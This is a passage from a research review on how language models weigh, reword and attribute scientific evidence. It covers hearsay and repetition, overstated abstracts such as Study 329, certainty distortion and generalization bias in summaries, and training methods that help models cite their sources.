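| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9% and 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 8% and 13% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5% and 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6% and 9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16% and 19% |
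| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16% and 22% |
| Qwen3 8B (local) | 18.6 | 2.0 | 15% and 17% |

These models therefore respond to the difference between fact and hearsay. Jhang does not say how large the reduction should be, because the dataset records only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. People rarely lie about festivals, so a small discount may be sensible. The last column shows that hearsay also made models move the probability the wrong way more often, which is harder to defend, because discounting hearsay would only make them move it less far in the same direction.

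The discount also differed between supporting and opposing sentences. For OLMo-2, "someone said" cut the effect of supporting sentences from 14.4 points to 4.7 and left the effect of opposing ones unchanged. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it mostly reduced the effect of opposing sentences. If a similar pattern held for science, OLMo-2 would discount an unreviewed paper mainly when the paper supported a claim, and GPT-6.1 Sol would do so mainly when it contradicted one.

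### Repeated text and independent evidence

Two sources that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they are at least partly independent. Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can overturn models' preference for institutional sources, and one version of their experiment shows what the models were responding to. Each prompt contained tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one value, and the model had to choose between a government agency's value and the one given by social media accounts.

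| How the accounts' value appeared | Average shift from repeating or adding accounts (percentage points) | Which value the models preferred |
|---|---|---|
| In two tables, from two different accounts | 33.9 | The accounts' |
| In two tables, from the same account | 30.0 | The accounts' |
| In one table, credited to two accounts | 6.2 | The government's |

A second copy of the same table from the same account adds no evidence, but it influenced the models almost as much as a second account with its own table. Crediting a second account in the same table had very little effect. The models were evidently influenced more by the number of copies of the text than by the number of accounts supporting it. In the case of the memory supplement, ten news stories based on one press release add no new data, but they could outweigh a single report of the failed replication.

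Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources and disregard repetition, which helped but in most cases didn't restore the original preference. Fine-tuning worked better. They trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same probabilities with and without a repeated table, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. The effect of repetition fell by about 78%, and the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference for government sources. Removing duplicates from the prompt would be simpler in this experiment, but real news stories paraphrase one another, and software that removes paraphrases could also remove a genuine second study.

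Two differences between the experiments probably explain why models preferred institutions in Schuster and colleagues' study but showed near-zero source discernment in Learn2Discern. The facts in Schuster and colleagues' tables were invented, so the models had no knowledge of their own to rely on, and a government agency differs from an anonymous account much more than one news site differs from another. The two studies agree on popularity, since models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. The models gave short, direct answers in both experiments, and models that reason before answering may do better.

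### How much evidence an answer is worth

Evidential status should also affect how easily a model changes its mind. A claim that rests on 40 participants should give way to new data much sooner than one that rests on 4,000. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested this with coin tosses, for which the right answer is exact. An observer who starts with no preference and sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss a probability of heads of

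p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses and 20 heads in 40 both give an estimate of 50% for the chance of heads. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate should rise to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

Li and colleagues gave nine open-weight models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, evidence from up to 64 tosses, followed by m new ones. They fitted the model's final estimate to the share of heads in the old tosses (π) and in the new ones (κ):

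final estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

The ratio m × a / S is the number of new tosses the old evidence was worth to the model. For an ideal observer, 64 old tosses are worth 64 new ones. For the models tested, they were worth between 20 and 53 when the prompt listed the results one by one, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest ones.

Models with 8 billion to 12 billion parameters gave a summary the weight of a few dozen tosses whether it reported 8 tosses or 64. If they treated studies the same way, they could hold a trial's conclusion equally firmly whether they read that it had 40 participants or 400. When the models first reasoned and wrote out the counts, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either format. Their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. Writing "one trial with 40 participants" before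 giving a conclusion might therefore help the model as well as the reader, provided the number is right.

### From news outlets to preprints and replications

These results are hard to apply to scientific papers because the experiments used different kinds of sources. A news outlet's reputation covers everything it publishes, whereas the status of a single scientific claim can change within months while its authors and most of its text stay the same. The attribution "someone said" doesn't indicate whether anyone has checked the claim. A model might ignore the difference between two newspapers and still respond to the words "failed to replicate", which bear directly on whether the claim is true.

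Jhang cites a 2025 experiment that comes closer. Kim and colleagues attributed evidence either to a professor's peer-reviewed paper or to an anonymous blog post. These sources also differ in author and type of publication, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of peer review. All the evidence supported the right answer, so the experiment also couldn't show whether models resist a false claim from a weak source. Jhang also cites a 2026 study of Turkish verb endings that mark the basis of a statement. People responded consistently to the source's credibility, while models responded inconsistently and often in the opposite direction.

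Nearly all of the medical claims that Tayebi Arasteh used report the result of a single trial, and the collection left out retraction notices. These data could therefore barely test whether the probes distinguish replicated findings from unreplicated ones, or retracted papers from intact ones. Thelwall tested retraction more directly by questioning three offline models, which recognised only about 15% of retracted papers.

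How strongly a model should respond also varies much more between kinds of evidential status than between newspapers. A model that hardly reacts to the word "preprint" may be weighing it correctly, but reacting just as little to a large failed replication would be a serious mistake.

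## What is lost when models learn from abstracts and reword findings

A model can judge a paper's status correctly and still misreport its finding. It may have seen only the abstract, which omits most of what the researchers did and some of what they found. Models also change findings when they reword them. In the supplement example, the preprint's call for a larger trial is missing from its abstract, so a model that read only the abstract can't repeat it. If the model then turns "improved recall in older adults" into "improves memory", it also drops details it had read, namely that the improvement was in recall and in older adults.

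### Why models often see only the abstract

Publishers usually make abstracts free and charge for the full article. Thelwall (2026) points out in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* that copyright and paywalls can keep developers from using the full text without a paid licence, so a model's training data may contain an article's abstract or a blog post about it but not the article itself. Kandpal and colleagues faced the same restriction with most arXiv papers.

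A model can also lack the full text when it answers a question. Some scholarly search tools cover only titles and abstracts. A retrieval system that has the whole article may pass the model just a few passages, or cut the text off at a fixed length. Authors tend to discuss a study's limitations near the end, where a cut-off easily removes them.

Thelwall tested whether papers claim more in the abstract than in the body. He gave GPT-OSS 120B the full text of articles from eight journals published by MDPI, in fields from agronomy to the humanities. For each article, the model first stated the main result and then rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors claimed it in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. The model gave all three scores for 14,149 articles. In six of the eight journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, the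 claim was about equally strong in all three sections.

This is indirect evidence about what models learn. Thelwall did not train a model on abstracts, or compare a model's answers after reading an abstract with its answers after reading the full paper. The ratings come from one model and one publisher, and the model was given the whole article when it scored each section. In some journals the conclusions were more confident than the abstract, so full papers contain strong versions of a claim as well as weak ones. MDPI also makes its full articles freely available, so developers have less need to rely on the abstracts.

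### An antidepressant trial and its abstract

An abstract can differ from the full paper by much more than a few missing hedges. *Efficacy of Paroxetine in the Treatment of Adolescent Major Depression* (Keller, Ryan and colleagues, 2001) reported a trial known as Study 329, in which 275 adolescents with major depression received paroxetine (sold as Paxil), imipramine (an older drug), or a placebo for eight weeks. GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of Paxil, paid for the trial.

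A trial's primary outcomes are the main test of a treatment. Researchers choose them in advance because a trial with many measures can easily produce a few significant differences by chance. Study 329 had two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton Rating Scale for Depression (HAM-D), on which a higher score means worse depression. One was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell to 8 or below or dropped by at least half. The other was the change in the total score.

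| Outcome after eight weeks | Paroxetine | Placebo | p-value | Result given in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response (primary) | 66.7% | 55.2% | 0.11 | No |
| HAM-D total score (primary) | 8.24 | 9.88 | 0.13 | No |
| HAM-D score of 8 or below | 63.3% | 46.0% | 0.02 | Yes |
| HAM-D depressed mood item | 0.99 | 1.53 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Depressed mood item from a diagnostic interview | 2.37 | 2.90 | 0.05 | Yes |
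| Clinician's rating of "much" or "very much" improved | 65.6% | 48.3% | 0.02 | Yes |
| Nine-item depression score from the interview | 16.59 | 19.27 | 0.07 | No |
| Clinician's average improvement rating (lower is better) | 2.37 | 2.73 | 0.09 | No |

The abstract includes the four results that favoured paroxetine at the 0.05 level and omits the other four, including both primary outcomes. Instead of response, it reports how many patients reached a HAM-D score of 8 or below. That is only half of the definition of response, and the methods section does not list it as a separate outcome. The abstract does mention that neither drug did better than placebo on ratings by parents or patients.

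The abstract also leaves out the serious adverse effects, which occurred in 11 of the 93 patients on paroxetine and 2 of the 87 on placebo. Ten of the 11 cases were psychiatric, and five of those involved problems such as suicidal thoughts or gestures. The doctors treating these patients blamed paroxetine for only one case, a headache. The abstract ends with the sentence "Paroxetine is generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents." A press release from Keller's university, Brown University's *Paxil treats major depression in adolescents, study finds* (2001), went a little further and called Paxil "a safe and effective treatment".

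The full text would help a model less than one might expect. Keller and colleagues' conclusion is as positive in the paper as in the abstract. Their results section lists "response (i.e., primary outcome measure)" among the measures on which paroxetine did better, and the p-value of 0.11 appears in a table. The processing used for peS2o removes tables, so a model trained on a paper prepared that way could learn that paroxetine had passed one of its two main tests. The remaining text would still include the serious adverse effects and the failure on the total HAM-D score.

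*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalysed the trial's full data and concluded that neither drug worked and that both increased harms. Average HAM-D scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo (p = 0.20), according to the medical news site MDedge. Anyone with the original table could have calculated the same two drops in 2001. The reanalysis added more on harms, uncovering more psychiatric problems in the paroxetine group.

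The paper's official status barely changed in this time. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil "Study 329" earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the journal first attached a notice on 30 September 2025, three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and its publisher. A judge has since dismissed the suit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'*. For 24 years, a model that looked up the paper would have found a peer-reviewed randomised trial with no warning from the journal. Other papers had cited it 451 times. The abstract was free, but the full article cost up to $41.50, according to the lawsuit.

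### Whether overstated abstracts mislead models

Spin is reporting that distorts a study's results, usually in the authors' favour, whether deliberately or through carelessness. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field. Authors may omit or swap outcomes, as in Study 329, draw conclusions that their statistics don't support, or extend a result to patients unlike those in the trial.

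*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether spin affects models, using 30 abstracts from an earlier experiment on cancer experts. Each abstract overstated the benefits of a cancer treatment that had failed on every primary outcome in its trial. The earlier researchers had written a second version of each abstract without the spin, keeping the length within 25 words of the original and replacing drug names with labels such as "treatment A". In one pair, "Treatment A was as effective as comparator B" became "Treatment A was not more effective than comparator B".

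Yun and colleagues asked 22 models to rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The models' ratings were 3.38 points higher on average for the version with spin. The experts' ratings had been only 0.71 points higher, and spin raised every model's ratings more than it raised theirs.

Some increase is reasonable, because the two versions sometimes give different results. In one trial of a test for precancerous changes in the cervix, the abstract with spin reported a significant improvement among women with mildly abnormal results, while the rewritten one gave the nonsignificant result for all the women. A reader who saw only the first version had reason to be more optimistic. But the experts read the same pairs, so this can't explain why the models' increase was nearly five times as large as theirs.

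Failure to recognise spin doesn't fully explain why models are swayed by it either. When Yun and colleagues asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Even models that scored above 80% were swayed more than the experts. Ahdritz and Kleiman similarly found that models could identify fan fiction as a poor source but kept using it.

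When the prompt told a model to check for spin before rating the treatment, the difference between the ratings for the spun and neutral versions fell from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling the model which abstracts contained spin reduced it to 1.94. On 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions, the initial difference was smaller (1.99) and checking first helped less. All of these models are old now, and newer ones may well be less affected by spin.

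The models also passed the spin on. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models write summaries at a ten-year-old's reading level, then asked three of them to rate the treatments from the summaries alone. Treatments scored 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from an abstract with spin. No human readers rated the summaries, but people who need a plain-language version are probably less able than a cancer specialist to notice the spin.

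A careful model could have flagged Study 329 as suspect from the abstract alone, which names both primary outcomes in its methods and gives a result for neither. To test whether small language models can make this kind of comparison, Ajdovec and colleagues gave them 2,496 pairs of outcomes, each with a trial's primary outcome and one its authors reported, and asked whether the two matched. A majority vote of three models was right 90% of the time, a modest gain over the 79% from always answering "no match". Older models with special training for the task do better. One recurring mistake was to accept an outcome that covered only part of the primary one, which is the substitution Keller and colleagues made. A more explicit prompt reduced this error.

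### How rewording changes certainty

Models can also distort a sound text when they reword it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a sentence from a radiology report that gave lung disease as one possible explanation for an unusual space behind the breastbone. When Qwen3 8B paraphrased the sentence, it presented lung disease as the cause.

To measure how often this happens, Belem and colleagues compare the certainty c that each text expresses:

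δ = c(reworded text) − c(original text)

Certainty distortion is the share of texts for which δ is not zero. The researchers measure this without calculating c. They show the two texts to another model, GPT-5.4 mini, without revealing which is the original, and ask which expresses its main finding with more certainty. The model answers on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". It then judges the pair again in the opposite order, and if the two answers favor different texts, the pair counts as a tie.

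Belem and colleagues checked this judge against 129 people on 240 pairs of texts. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the average human answer, while a typical person's answers had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of everyone else's. The judge is therefore at least as good as one ordinary reader, but ordinary readers don't agree very well about certainty: their agreement was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The measure also counts slight changes, so the percentages below include many that a reader might not notice.

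Five models reworded 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. They paraphrased both kinds, rewrote the scientific findings as if for The New York Times, and simplified the radiology sentences for patients.

| Model | Average | Science, as news | Science, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified | Radiology, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.4% | 69.3% | 64.0% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
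| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.7% | 75.3% | 60.2% | 26.8% | 24.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 74.8% | 48.1% | 20.1% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.5% | 57.7% | 43.1% | 18.2% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.0% | 44.3% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% |

The Claude, Gemini and Qwen models increased certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they decreased it, in both scientific findings and radiology sentences. Llama was balanced on scientific findings but weakened radiology sentences more often than it strengthened them. GPT-5.4 nano was roughly balanced on scientific findings but strengthened radiology sentences three times as often as it weakened them.

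News-style rewriting was worst partly because Claude and Gemini used stock phrases from science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find". But imitating journalists doesn't fully explain the result. When Belem and colleagues applied the same measure to real news sentences about the same findings, certainty had shifted in only 23.9% of them. The comparison is loose, because the journalists weren't asked to rewrite a single sentence and may have had other information.

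Belem and colleagues asked the models how strongly they believed each scientific claim and found no meaningful correlation between their answers and the change in certainty when they reworded it. A reader therefore shouldn't take firmer wording as a sign that the model has more evidence for the claim.

Larger models were not consistently better. On news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the full GPT-5.4's rate of 46.1% was slightly higher than that of its smallest version. GPT-5.4 lowered the certainty of claims about twice as often as it raised it, so it was more prone to hedging too much. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

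Text on the web may pass through several models before another model learns from it. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. Most of the change to scientific findings came in the first round, but the change to radiology sentences kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. This may be because radiology sentences contain about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per word as the scientific findings, which left more to lose after each round, but Belem and colleagues haven't shown this.

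When Belem and colleagues told the models to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of sentences that were more or less certain than their source fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Increases in certainty became about as rare as decreases, which removed the overall bias, but someone asking about one supplement could still get an answer that overstates or understates the certainty of the evidence.

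### How summaries broaden a finding

A summary can keep every hedge and still claim too much. "The supplement may improve memory" sounds more cautious than "people over 60 who took the supplement recalled slightly more words", but it covers people of all ages and every kind of memory. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three such changes:

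- A statement about the people in a study becomes one about a whole category, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A result moves from the past tense to the present. For example, caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats in a trial, but in ChatGPT's summary it "does not significantly increase" them.
- A description becomes a recommendation.

They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The table shows how many of the 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the newer models' summaries of them, contained at least one of these broad claims.

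| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across all prompts, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B produced 26 to 73 more broad conclusions per hundred than the originals did. One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", much as Brown University had described Paxil.

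Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the originals, and they recommend Claude for this kind of work. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet doubled the number of broad conclusions, from 20 to 40, and the increase only narrowly missed significance (p = 0.064). The nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that its summaries were faithful.

For 100 medical articles, they also compared summaries by some of the models with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. (If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained one, about 68% of the models' would have.) The experts were writing for other specialists,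 and a university press office might have done no better than the models.

A broad conclusion can be correct. "Smoking causes cancer", for example, is a present-tense claim about people in general, and it is well supported. Peters and Chin-Yee classified sentences by their form and did not judge whether the evidence supported them. Their results show that models departed from the text they were summarising, which is a fault in a summary even when the broader claim is true.

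Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Belem and colleagues' instructions probably worked better because they named the property to preserve. The two studies also had conflicting results on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At the lowest setting, Peters and Chin-Yee found 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion, whereas Belem and colleagues found 9% to 20% more certainty distortion. The studies tested different models and measured different things, so a user can't count on a low or a high temperature to keep a summary faithful.

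The more recent *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that models write this way partly because they favour generic claims. Models in the study rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones such as "parental warmth is protective", more highly than laypeople or experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generic sentences for reporting science, while the human participants clearly disliked them. The study did not repeat the summary experiment on newer models, but its results make it less likely that the tendency has disappeared.

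Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers have their systems summarise results in the past tense, which would also make it natural to mention the participants: "In one trial, 20 adults over 60 who took the supplement recalled two more words than 20 who took a placebo." That would prevent much of the broadening, but it couldn't restore the outcomes missing from an abstract like that of Study 329. The most useful addition in that case would be a note that the model was given only the abstract. A retrieval system can easily add this note because it can record which text it fetched. A model answering from its weights would need to have stored what kind of document it learned the claim from.

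## Whether models can be trained to remember where a claim came from

Suppose a model learned about the memory supplement from the preprint's abstract, and someone asks, "Does this supplement improve memory?" The question doesn't name the preprint or mention the extra words participants remembered. To reply that one preprint reported a small gain, the model must recall the finding from the topic alone, and then the source from the finding.

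Ordinary training teaches a model a finding much better than it teaches the finding's source. News reports and later papers restate the finding in many wordings, but the fact that it came from a preprint may appear only once, in a header that the developer strips out. Text order also matters because next-token training teaches a model to predict later text from earlier text. A title at the top of a page therefore helps the model learn to recall the finding from the title, but a user who asks where the finding came from needs the model to do the reverse.

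A model can therefore answer many scientific questions correctly while rarely being able to identify where it learned the answers. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1, now an old model, questions drawn from arXiv papers. Its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but its citations almost never named the paper the question came from. This test is harsh because another paper could support the same answer, and GPT-4.1 had no list of titles to choose from.

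### Identifiers inside the training text

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, tried to train a model to link claims to their sources. They generated 100,000 short documents about invented people, each with facts about two to four of them. One document lists Lora Johnston's employer (Microsoft Teams), Kyle Goodwin's university (Washington State University), and jobs, degrees or birthdays for two other people. Its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", combines the first three letters of the four surnames in random order. The researchers trained the model in two stages and then tested it.

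1. The researchers insert each document's identifier into its text, then continue the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on the result. Training software usually packs several documents into one sequence. Khalifa and colleagues stop the model from looking across document boundaries, because otherwise it links identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents.
2. They fine-tune the model on questions about half of the documents. Asked where Lora Johnston works, it learns to give the employer and then the identifier.
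3. They test it on 20,000 questions about the other half. The model has read these documents with their identifiers but has never practised citing them. Software restricts its citations to identifiers that exist.

The position of the identifier greatly affected how well the model cited. It cited poorly when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. Khalifa and colleagues think the model had linked the identifier to the whole document, whereas a question supplies only one fact. With the identifier after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and gave the right citation for 47.3% of those correct answers. It therefore got both right about 42% of the time, whereas a random guess at the document would succeed once in 100,000 tries.

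Repeating the identifier added about 80% more tokens to the training text and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. Another version added fewer tokens by putting the identifier only at the end of the document, and taught the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it. This worked reasonably well, although reciting the document makes every answer longer.

The surnames could have revealed the answer, since a question about Lora Johnston contains the letters "joh". Khalifa and colleagues checked 352,000 pairs of questions about different people with the same surname and found that the model's ten best guesses hardly overlapped. When they used random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, the share of correct answers with the right citation fell only to 39.8%, so most of the result doesn't depend on the surnames.

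Citation also required data augmentation, in this case adding copies of each document with its sentences reordered. Copying facts into other documents instead improved the model's answers but not its citations. A likely reason is that when a document repeats its identifier, the model can copy it from the previous sentence, so only the first sentence makes the model recall the identifier from a fact alone. Reordering the sentences changes which fact comes first.

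These documents are much simpler than scientific papers. Each fact appears in only one of them, whereas the supplement claim appears in five texts of different status. Documents with more facts were also harder to cite, and a journal article contains far more facts than any of these.

### Citing real papers from memory

Huang and colleagues tried the same idea on real text. They used about 390 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, arXiv papers and invented documents, with each document's title as its identifier. In early tests, models memorised titles better than numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct citations for Qwen2.5 7B after different kinds of extra pretraining, each followed by fine-tuning on answers with citations.

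| Extra pretraining | arXiv papers | Invented documents | Web pages | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 20.0 |
| Title at the end of each passage | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 24.1 |
| Title after each fact | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| Added questions that name a title and ask for its facts | 23.6 | 12.6 | 18.6 | 26.7 |
| Added answers that combine several documents and cite them | 30.8 | 21.6 | 28.0 | 31.4 |
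| Both kinds of added text | 32.6 | 24.4 | 29.3 | 30.9 |

Simply attaching the title nearly failed on scientific papers, even when the title came after every fact, an arrangement that had worked on the invented biographies. Wikipedia was easier from the start because an article's title usually names the subject of the question.

Other language models wrote the added text, which restated facts in new words and linked titles to facts and facts to titles. Training on it raised correct citations of arXiv papers from 2.4% to 32.6%, while the accuracy of the answers hardly changed (65.7 and 66.6 out of 100). The model already had most of the scientific knowledge it would have after training, and mostly lacked the link to the papers.

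A further test on the invented documents measured storing a title separately from recalling it. The model trained on passages that ended with their titles picked the right title 27.0% of the time when shown a whole document. More training on the same text raised this to 74.6%, but lowered the model's success from 7.8% to 6.0% when it had only a question and its own answer. With both kinds of added text, it succeeded 95.2% of the time from the whole document and 54.2% from a question and its answer. A developer who checked only whether a model could match documents to their titles would badly overestimate how well it could cite them.

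Teaching this ability takes a lot of extra training text. Huang and colleagues added seven times the length of the original documents, and citations were still improving when they raised that to sixteen times. The four scholarly sources in the Common Pile contain roughly 88 billion tokens before repetition, so seven times as much would be about 620 billion tokens, well over half of Comma's training run. If the results carried over, around two-thirds of the citations to scientific papers would still be wrong after that training. Citing from memory beat retrieval when the search system was poor, but good retrieval beat citing from memory, and combining the two generally worked best.

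### One tag for each dataset

Identifying the dataset behind an answer is easier than identifying the document, and it may be all that a developer needs in order to fix a fault. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, gave each training dataset its own tag. Every example appears in training twice. One copy is an ordinary question and answer. In the other, a special debug marker comes before the question and the dataset's tag comes after the answer. Training minimises

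total loss = ordinary loss + β × loss on the tagged copy

where β sets how much the tagged copies count. Users normally see ordinary answers, and a developer who adds the marker also sees the tag.

Mo and colleagues tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters and five datasets covering invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous knowledge. The models gave the right tag 95.9% and 95.7% of the time on questions they had not trained on, averaged over the datasets. They were weakest on common misconceptions, at 84.8% and 90.2%.

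A separate classifier with 1 billion parameters, trained to sort texts into the same five datasets from the text alone, did slightly better (98.0% and 98.6%). Subject and style are evidently enough to tell these datasets apart, so the larger models' high scores don't show that they remember where they learned something.

Other tests come closer to measuring whether models remember a claim's source. When Mo and colleagues gave each of 199 invented authors a separate tag, the models identified the right tag more often than the text-matching methods did. The models also named the right dataset every time on newly written questions that combined facts about these authors. But each author is still a separate subject, so a model could learn which tag goes with which name.

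Some answers draw on more than one source, as an answer about the supplement would. Mo and colleagues tested this with questions that needed facts from two tagged texts, and the models succeeded more than 99% of the time. The scoring was generous, though. It counted a success if both tags appeared at least once in ten attempts, and it apparently did not penalize wrong tags, which would make a status report less reliable.

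The supplement's five texts are all on the same subject, so a model can't use subject to identify which one a claim came from, and style is little help in distinguishing a preprint from its journal version. Mo and colleagues leave open whether the method could handle millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could fine-tune a model to give false tags, which would make invented claims more credible.

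### A web address before each document

Even without labels, a model has to guess what kind of text it is reading in order to predict the next word. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this for a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit:

p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, source) × p(source | text so far)

The sum is over the two sources. A few sentences in the style of Reddit raise the probability that the text comes from Reddit, and the model continues accordingly. If a label names the source, the model doesn't have to infer it from the style.

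In the supplement example, suppose that "boosts" has a 50% chance of following "Daily capsule" in a news report and a 2% chance in a journal article. A model that thinks both sources equally likely gives the word a probability of 26%, for a loss of about 1.35. If a label identifies the text as news, the probability rises to 50% and the loss falls to about 0.69. (These probabilities are invented.)

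Metadata conditioning puts a label describing the source before each training document. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) used the website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without labels. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens performed as well on average as one trained without labels on 240 billion.

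Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a larger saving with full web addresses. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. There was almost no gain unless the prompt contained five worked examples. Labels for quality or topic did not speed up training, and adding a quality score to the web address cancelled the benefit of the address.

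A follow-up, *Beyond URLs*, suggests that those quality and topic labels were too coarse. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) tried more detailed labels and also placed labels after the text. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 100 billion tokens.

| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score with three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
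| Quality score with two digits | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Models trained with either the web address or the two-digit quality score placed before the text took 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final performance. This greatly shortened training, but the final scores differed by a point or less. The quality score also has little to do with evidence. It is a program's estimate of how educational a page is, learned from a language model's ratings, so a retracted paper could still score highly.

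Gao and colleagues tested whether the names in web addresses matter by replacing every domain name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average score was 56.7 with either real names or random strings, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training. The model benefited from seeing which documents belonged together, and the names themselves added nothing. It could still have learned that documents under some strings are more reliable than others, but the benchmarks can't show whether it did.

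These experiments showed a gain in training efficiency. The benchmarks mostly test school science, everyday reasoning and general knowledge, and the researchers did not ask the models how well a claim was supported. The models also were not trained to produce the labels that came before the text, because the researchers left those labels out of the loss.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues did train the model to predict labels placed after the text, and its predictions of two-digit quality scores were very accurate. But the model had the document in its context when it made them, and Huang and colleagues' results show how much of that ability can disappear when the model is given only a question.

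Developers already use source labels in larger models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters whose training documents began with a readable label for content type (such as code, book, paper or web), language, domain and source. At first the model also learned to predict the label, but later in training the label only provided context. The "paper" type doesn't separate preprints from reviewed articles or retracted ones, but the same format could easily include those distinctions.

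*MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping geographic information during training on news, and recommends that developers stop stripping it out. It also suggests testing publication dates and source types. Dates would help with a question such as "Who is the president?", where the right answer depends on when the text appeared. They would also help with scientific claims, whose status changes over time.

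### Finding the source from outside the model

If a developer keeps the training data, software can search it for the source of an answer, so the model does not need to remember the source. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built such a system, *OLMoTrace*, for the open OLMo models. It searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

1. The system finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. Its index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.
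2. It keeps the stretches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 of them for an answer of 458 tokens.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch. If more than ten contain it, the system picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and ranks the documents by how closely their words match the question and answer.

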